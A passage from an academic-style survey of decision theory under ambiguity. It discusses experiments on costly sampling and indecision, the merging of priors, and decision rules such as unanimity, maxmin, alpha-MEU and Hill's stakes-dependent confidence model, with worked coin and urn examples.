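In all these experiments, subjects got their samples for free. In *Learning under Ambiguity when Information Acquisition is Costly*, Georgalos and Hey (2019) tested Epstein and Ji's theory of costly sampling on 114 subjects, who each played 20 rounds. One bag held equal numbers of red and blue tokens, and the other had a majority of one colour, which changed at random between rounds. A correct bet won £10. Before betting, subjects could pay 2 or 4 pence per second, depending on the treatment, to watch a noisy signal of the majority colour.

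Subjects bought information in 64 percent of rounds. 39 percent of subjects did so in every round, and 10 percent never did. When subjects didn't sample, they bet on the known bag 74 percent of the time, as Epstein and Ji's theory predicts for very ambiguity-averse agents. But after sampling, they still bet on the known bag 14 percent of the time, which the theory rules out. This happened about twice as often when the majority was small. Georgalos and Hey suggest that these subjects saw signals close to zero and took them as noise.

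The experiment shows that people pass up evidence that could improve their bets, but ambiguity may not be the reason. The computer picked the majority colour at random, so a subject who thought the two colours equally likely faced only risk, and might have skipped the signal to save money or effort.

### Looking for indecision itself

To detect incompleteness, an experiment has to let people do something other than pick one of two options. Cettolin and Riedl let subjects leave a choice to a random device with fixed odds, and found evidence of incompleteness due to multiple priors. Suppose a subject compares a bet on an ambiguous event with lotteries whose known chance of winning rises from 0.3 to 0.7. A maxmin subject is indifferent at only one chance of winning, so they would be willing to use the device for at most one lottery. A subject who follows the unanimity rule and whose probabilities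 for the event range from 0.4 to 0.6 might use it for every lottery between those values.

In *Indecisiveness* (Qiu, 2019), subjects used a slider to set the probability of receiving €20 in a month instead of a sum paid immediately. They did this for several immediate sums between €11 and €20. An expected utility maximiser would set the probability to 0 or 1 except when exactly indifferent, which could happen for at most one of the sums. The vast majority of subjects chose a probability strictly between 0 and 1 for at least two.

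But mixing doesn't prove that a person's final ranking is incomplete. Qiu models people as having several utility functions and completing their preferences with a concave average over them. In Qiu's example, someone has two equally weighted utility functions, which value an option at 0 and 1. This person strictly prefers a mixture whenever the alternative's utility is certain and between 0.27 and 0.5. Under ambiguity, someone with complete preferences would also find mixtures attractive if they averaged over probabilities in the same concave way.

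Neither experiment shows whether indecision declines with evidence. Qiu's options involved no ambiguous event, and Cettolin and Riedl did not give subjects growing samples from an urn. A more direct test would offer subjects a random device after 0, 10, 100 and 1,000 draws, and record the range of known lotteries for which each subject used it. This range would be close to Karni and Vierø's measure of incompleteness. If subjects were undecided only because of ambiguity about a fixed urn, the range should narrow towards the observed frequency.

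### Slow learning and no learning

Even this experiment could not show what happens in the limit. After 500 draws, Bricet's largest sample, the imprecise Dirichlet range for the next draw is 0.004 wide with s = 2, 0.29 with s = 200 and 0.95 with s = 10,000. Someone whose range has hardly moved may be learning very slowly, or not at all if their set contains every Beta prior. For any number of draws, a large enough finite s makes these two cases too similar to tell apart. Observed neutrality is also inconclusive, because an agent that weights its best and worst cases equally shows no ambiguity aversion, however wide its range.

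Persistent ambiguity in the laboratory would not refute a merging theorem either. Subjects may doubt that the urn stays the same between draws, in which case a lasting range of probabilities could be reasonable, as it was for Epstein and Schneider's changing urns. They may also update by a different rule from the one the theorem assumes. In *Learning under ambiguity: An experiment in gradual information processing*, Ngangoué (2021) asked subjects for the prices at which they would buy and sell an asset with an ambiguous payoff distribution. For 54 percent of subjects, the prices fitted prior-by-prior updating. The theorems may not describe how the rest behave, even if their initial priors satisfy every condition.

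## If preferences will become complete, what should the agent prefer now?

An agent whose priors merge uniformly can expect to rank almost every pair of acts eventually, but it may not know now which act in a pair it will prefer. Expecting complete preferences later therefore doesn't show that its preferences ought to be complete already, even if missing information is the only reason they aren't.

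### Averaging over what the agent will learn

Suppose a coin lands heads with a chance of either 0.3 or 0.7. The agent's priors give the 0.7 bias a probability w, which can be anything from 0.2 to 0.8. The chance of heads on the next toss is

0.7w + 0.3(1 − w) = 0.3 + 0.4w,

which runs from 0.38 to 0.62, so the agent can't rank a bet on heads against a lottery with an even chance of the same prize. If it knew the bias, it could rank them whichever bias it was. It would prefer the bet if the bias were 0.7 and the lottery if the bias were 0.3.

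To use this fact today, the agent has to average over the two biases, with weights that depend on the prior. With w = 0.2, the expected chance of heads once it knows the bias is 0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.38. With w = 0.8, it is 0.62. In both cases, this equals the chance of heads today under the same prior.

The general rule is the law of iterated expectations. Let h be the difference in utility between acts f and g, and let the sum run over the possible results E of an experiment. Then for any prior P,

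Σ P(E) · E_P[h | E] = Σ E_P[h · 1_E] = E_P[h],

where 1_E is 1 if E occurs and 0 otherwise. The first step is the definition of a conditional expectation, and the second holds because exactly one result occurs. An infinite record of evidence obeys the same law. So if f is better than g under one prior today and worse under another, the two priors' expectations of their own future estimates differ in the same way. Their future agreement gives the agent no reason to side with either of them now.

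The agent also can't adopt today the probability to which its priors will converge, because that probability is either 0.3 or 0.7 and the priors differ on which is more likely.

If the agent would prefer f to g after every possible result, it should prefer f now, because by the same averaging f is better under every prior. *Dynamically Consistent Objective and Subjective Rationality* (Bastianello, Faro and Santos, 2020) explains that the unanimity rule with prior-by-prior updating has this property, called dynamic consistency. For example, whichever bias it discovered, the agent would prefer the bet on heads to a lottery with a 0.25 chance of winning, and it already prefers the bet. But if the agent has no ranking of f and g now and will have one after every result, it must prefer f after some results and g after others.

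Sometimes the agent should prefer an option that it would never choose with full information. Suppose it can bet on heads, bet on tails, or take a lottery with a 0.65 chance of the prize. If it knew the coin's bias, it would choose whichever bet had a 0.7 chance of winning. For now, neither bet has a chance above 0.62 under any of its priors, so the agent prefers the lottery to both.

The prospect of learning does affect whether the agent should wait. The table gives the agent's chance of winning if it bets on heads now, takes the even lottery now, or learns the bias first and then takes the better option.

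| Probability of the 0.7 bias | Bet on heads now | Lottery now | Learn the bias, then choose |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.2 | 0.38 | 0.50 | 0.54 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| 0.8 | 0.62 | 0.50 | 0.66 |

Waiting beats both immediate choices by at least 0.04 under every prior in the set. If the prize is $100 and utility is proportional to money, the agent would pay any amount below $4 to learn the bias first. It therefore prefers waiting to choosing either option now, even though it can't rank the two options against each other.

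### Unfinished judgements

The economist Amartya Sen distinguishes two kinds of incompleteness. It is tentative if the agent has not yet ranked two options but might after more thought or information. It is assertive if the agent holds that the options can't be ranked. When the conditions for uniform merging hold, incompleteness from ambiguity is tentative, apart from near-ties. Someone whose values conflict may assert that two outcomes can't be ranked, and evidence about the world need not change that.

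Preferences that are only tentatively incomplete are still incomplete now, and an agent may have to choose whether or not it has finished judging. Sen (1997), in *Maximization and the Act of Choice*, calls this "decisional inescapability". He distinguishes optimal options, which are at least as good as every alternative, from maximal ones, which are not worse than any alternative. For the agent with the coin, the bet and the even lottery are both maximal and neither is optimal. In *Reason and Justice*, Sen holds that reasoning about a choice can be finished without identifying an optimal option. On this view, the agent can reasonably take either the bet or the lottery today without inventing a preference between them.

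Isaac Levi reached a similar position by thinking about inquiry. He thought that someone who suspends judgement between several probability distributions should treat them all as permissible until there is a reason to rule some out. Choosing one at the start would prejudge the question the inquiry is meant to answer. Levi thought an agent could act before resolving such a conflict, but his test for acceptable choices is stricter than Sen's. An option passes only if it has the highest expected utility under at least one permissible distribution.

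The two tests differ if the agent can bet on heads, bet on tails, or take a lottery with a 0.45 chance of the prize. Each bet has a chance as low as 0.38 under some prior, so the agent prefers neither bet to the lottery, and the lottery is maximal. But under every prior at least one of the bets has a chance of 0.5 or more, so the lottery is never the best option and fails Levi's test. Levi's verdict seems right here, since the agent can get a chance of exactly 0.5 by tossing a fair coin to pick between the two bets. When several options pass, Levi lets the agent choose among them with a further test, such as which has the least bad worst case, without settling which distribution to believe.

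James Joyce holds that beliefs should be only as definite as the evidence for them. If so, evidence that will arrive tomorrow gives no reason to narrow them today. Knowing that a blood test will settle a diagnosis tells a patient nothing about whether they are ill. The agent's priors all give each bias a probability of at least 0.2, so belief inertia is not a problem.

### The case for choosing a prior anyway

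Many Bayesians reply that the agent has to start with some prior, so it should choose a reasonable one. If the choice was poor, the evidence will soon outweigh it. In the coin example, each head multiplies the odds on the 0.7 bias by 7/3, and each tail multiplies them by 3/7. A lead of two heads therefore makes the bet better than the even lottery under every prior in the set, and a lead of two tails makes it worse. After ten tosses, the priors disagree about the choice only if exactly five tosses landed heads, which has about a 10 percent chance with either bias.

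This is a good reason not to worry much about the prior when choosing after ten tosses. It doesn't help with a choice before the first toss, when a prior with w = 0.2 favours the lottery and one with w = 0.8 favours the bet. The argument also supports the undecided agent as much as the Bayesian, because if ten tosses usually make the prior irrelevant, they also usually give the undecided agent a ranking.

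A stronger argument is that indecision can cost the agent money before the evidence arrives. Adam Elga argued in 2010 that no satisfactory decision rule for imprecise probabilities properly handles pairs of bets like the following. The first bet wins $15 if the coin lands heads and loses $10 if it lands tails. The second, offered immediately afterwards on the same toss, has the opposite payoffs. If utility is proportional to money, each bet is worth between −$0.50 and $5.50 under the agent's priors, so the agent can't rank either against refusing it. The unanimity rule therefore lets the agent refuse both, even though taking both guarantees $5. With any single prior from the set, the agent would take at least one.

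An agent that knows both offers are coming can avoid this mistake, because it prefers taking both to refusing both. But after taking the first bet, it has no preference between taking and refusing the second, so it needs to stick to its plan. The problem gives an undecided agent a reason to plan ahead or to adopt some complete rule for choosing, but it doesn't show which prior is right.

### A second ranking for forced choices

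The agent can keep its incomplete ranking and add a complete one for use when it must choose. In the model of Gilboa and colleagues, the complete ranking judges each act by its worst case. The bet's lowest chance of winning is 0.38, so the agent takes the even lottery. They acknowledge that this rule is extreme if the set of priors represents hard evidence. If the agent isn't required to lean towards unambiguous acts, it can apply the worst-case rule to a smaller set of priors drawn from the original one. If its complete ranking must also satisfy independence, the smaller set contains only one prior. The agent then chooses as a precise Bayesian would, while its incomplete ranking still records which preferences it could justify to others. Gilboa and colleagues recognise that some people will find the choice of that prior too arbitrary.

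Frick, Iijima and Le Yaouanq (2021), in *Objective rationality foundations for (dynamic) α-MEU*, give the best case some weight as well. Their agent values an act f at

α · min E_P[u(f)] + (1 − α) · max E_P[u(f)],

where α lies between 0 and 1 and the minimum and maximum are over the same set of priors that the unanimity rule uses. Their main condition compares acts with prospects that involve no ambiguity. The agent must choose f over g if f has at least as much security and at least as much potential. More security means that f is at least as good, in the incomplete ranking, as every such prospect that g equals or beats. More potential means that any such prospect that equals or beats f also equals or beats g. For the coin, the value of the bet is 0.62 − 0.24α, as a share of the prize's utility, so the agent takes the bet if α is below one half and the even lottery if α is above it.

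Their analysis also shows why the agent should keep its incomplete ranking once it has a complete one. Two agents face three possible states. The first gives state 1 a probability from 1/3 to 2/3, divides the rest equally between the other states, and values each act by its worst case. The second also divides the rest equally, but its range for state 1 is 1/6 to 5/6, and it gives the worst case a weight α of 3/4 and the best case a weight of 1/4. The two agents make identical choices between all acts. For example, both value a bet on state 1 at a third of the prize. Both then learn that state 3 did not occur and update prior by prior. The first agent's range for state 1 becomes 0.50 to 0.80, and the second's becomes 0.29 to 0.91, so the first values the bet at 0.50 of the prize and the second at 0.44. The complete ranking doesn't determine how an agent should learn, because that depends on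 its set of priors, which the incomplete ranking identifies.

Both completions give up independence, and they can also give up the consistency between present and future choices that the unanimity rule preserves. Bastianello and colleagues describe climate policy advisers who consider three scenarios, in which the climate's sensitivity to carbon dioxide is low, medium or high. The advisers know only that the low scenario has a 1/3 chance. Suppose they put the medium scenario's chance between 1/6 and 1/2 and give the rest to the high one. Policy A succeeds if sensitivity is low or high, and policy B succeeds if it is medium or high. A's chance of success is between 1/2 and 5/6, and B's is exactly 2/3, so the worst-case rule selects B.

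Tomorrow the experts will learn whether sensitivity is high. If it is, both policies succeed. If it isn't, A's chance of success lies between 0.40 and 0.67 and B's between 0.33 and 0.60, so A is better under the worst-case rule. The experts can foresee that they may regret choosing B but never A. Under the unanimity rule, they can't rank the policies today or after learning that sensitivity isn't high, so they have no preference to reverse.

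Bastianello and colleagues remove the regret by enlarging the initial set of priors, much as Epstein and Ji did, so that it combines every admissible probability for tomorrow's news with every admissible opinion about what follows from it. In the enlarged set, the worst case is 0.50 for A and 0.44 for B, so the experts choose A from the start. But B's chance of success, which was exactly 2/3, now runs from 0.44 to 0.80, so the experts can no longer rank B above a lottery with a 0.6 chance of the same success. Making their forced choices consistent over time has therefore made their underlying preferences less complete.

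### More priors for higher stakes

People often act on a weak opinion when little is at stake. Hill gives an example in *Incomplete preferences and confidence* (2016). Someone has seen 15 draws from an urn of black and white balls, and nine were black. One bet wins $15 if the next ball is black and loses $10 if it is white. Another bet on the same draw wins $1.5 million or loses $1 million. If utility is proportional to money, both bets are favourable when the chance of black is above 0.4. The draws are enough to reject a chance of 0.4 at the 10 percent significance level, but not at stricter levels. Hill thinks it reasonable to accept the small bet on this evidence and remain undecided about the large one.

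In his model, the agent has a nested family of sets of priors in place of a single set. A larger set represents fewer beliefs, each held with more confidence. The agent considers f at least as good as g if and only if

E_P[u(f)] ≥ E_P[u(g)] for every P in D(f, g),

where D(f, g) is the set that matches the stakes of the choice. Higher stakes call for a set at least as large. Hill leaves open how to measure stakes, which could depend, for instance, on the worst possible outcome or on the largest difference between the two acts. If the agent with the coin consults only values of w from 0.55 to 0.65 for a $1 prize, it gives heads a chance between 0.52 and 0.56 and prefers the bet to the even lottery. For a $10,000 prize, it might consult the full range from 0.2 to 0.8 and have no preference.

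This model violates independence, under which anyone who accepts the small bet on the urn must also accept the large one. Hill keeps a weaker requirement, that if the agent has a preference in both choices, the two preferences must go in the same direction. He weakens transitivity in a similar way. If the agent's largest set of priors merges uniformly, so do all the smaller sets inside it, and the agent comes to rank high-stakes versions of bets that it could at first rank only at low stakes.

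When the agent can't postpone a choice, Hill describes two ways to complete its preferences. It can respect confidence, by using only the beliefs it holds confidently enough for the stakes and applying a cautious rule, such as judging each option by its worst case. Or it can go on hunches, by using its smallest set of priors, which reflects even its weakly held beliefs. Hill suggests that a governor deciding whether to permit a nuclear plant might respect confidence, while an entrepreneur with a gut feeling might go on hunches.

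Respecting confidence can produce a cycle if the agent compares acts by their lowest expected payoffs and measures the stakes separately for each pair of acts. In Hill's example, act f pays 500 for certain, act g pays 4,100 in state s and −2,000 in state t, and act h pays 1,000 in s and nothing in t. The agent's best estimate of the probability of s is 0.6. For any pair that includes g, a loss of 2,000 is possible, so the agent lets the probability of s range from 0.4 to 0.8. The lowest expected payoffs are 500 for f, 440 for g and 400 for h, so it chooses f over g and g over h. Between f and h no loss is possible, so it uses 0.6 alone, values h at 600, and chooses h over f. Hill shows that the agent can avoid such cycles by assigning stakes to each act instead of each pair.

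Going on hunches is especially simple if the smallest set contains a single prior. The agent then has a best estimate for every event and maximises expected utility when forced to choose. It differs from an ordinary Bayesian only when it is free to postpone the choice. Hill points out that this agent can form exact probabilities, so its dispute with the precise Bayesian is about whether it should act on them.

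### Trading completeness against transitivity

Unanimity keeps preferences transitive by leaving some pairs unranked. In 2011, Ehud Lehrer and Roee Teper proposed the opposite rule, under which f is at least as good as g if f's expected utility is at least as high as g's under at least one prior. These "justifiable" preferences are always complete but need not be transitive. For example, the agent with the coin would consider the bet on heads exactly as good as a lottery with a 0.50 chance of winning, and also exactly as good as one with a 0.51 chance, although it strictly prefers the second lottery to the first.

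Nakamura and Yanagita (2025), in *Partially rational preferences under ambiguity*, study a family of rules that includes both unanimity and justifiability. In general, the agent has several sets of priors, like a committee whose members are each unsure. The agent can compare f with g by checking whether at least one member's priors all support f, or whether every member has at least one prior that supports f. Nakamura and Yanagita prove that within this family, preferences are complete exactly when the agent can be represented as accepting f if it passes either test.

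They also consider a weak form of transitivity. If an unambiguous prospect x is at least as good as an act f, and f is at least as good as another unambiguous prospect y, then x must be at least as good as y. The justifiable agent violates this condition because it counts the 0.50 lottery as at least as good as the bet, and the bet as at least as good as the 0.51 lottery, even though it prefers the 0.51 lottery to the 0.50 lottery. Preferences in the family satisfy weak transitivity exactly when the agent can be represented as requiring both comparisons to support f. Completeness makes the agent more willing to accept a comparison, while weak transitivity makes it less willing. An agent that satisfies both conditions averages f's advantage in the two comparisons.

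With just one set of priors, this average is half the sum of the largest and smallest differences in expected utility. For the coin, the bet on heads differs from the even lottery by between −0.12 and 0.12, so the agent is indifferent. With more than two priors, the rule can still lead to cycles. Suppose the set consists of three priors and their mixtures, and the table gives the expected utility of each act.

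| Act | First prior | Second prior | Third prior |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| f | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| g | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| h | 3 | 0 | 3 |

The agent prefers f to g because the largest difference in favour of f is 2 and the largest against it is 1. For the same reason, it prefers g to h and h to f. Under the unanimity rule, it would rank none of these pairs. Under the worst-case rule, it would choose g but violate independence. To have preferences that are complete, fully transitive and independent, and that satisfy the usual continuity and monotonicity conditions, the agent must use a single prior. It would have to pick that prior today, without relying on the agreement it expects later.
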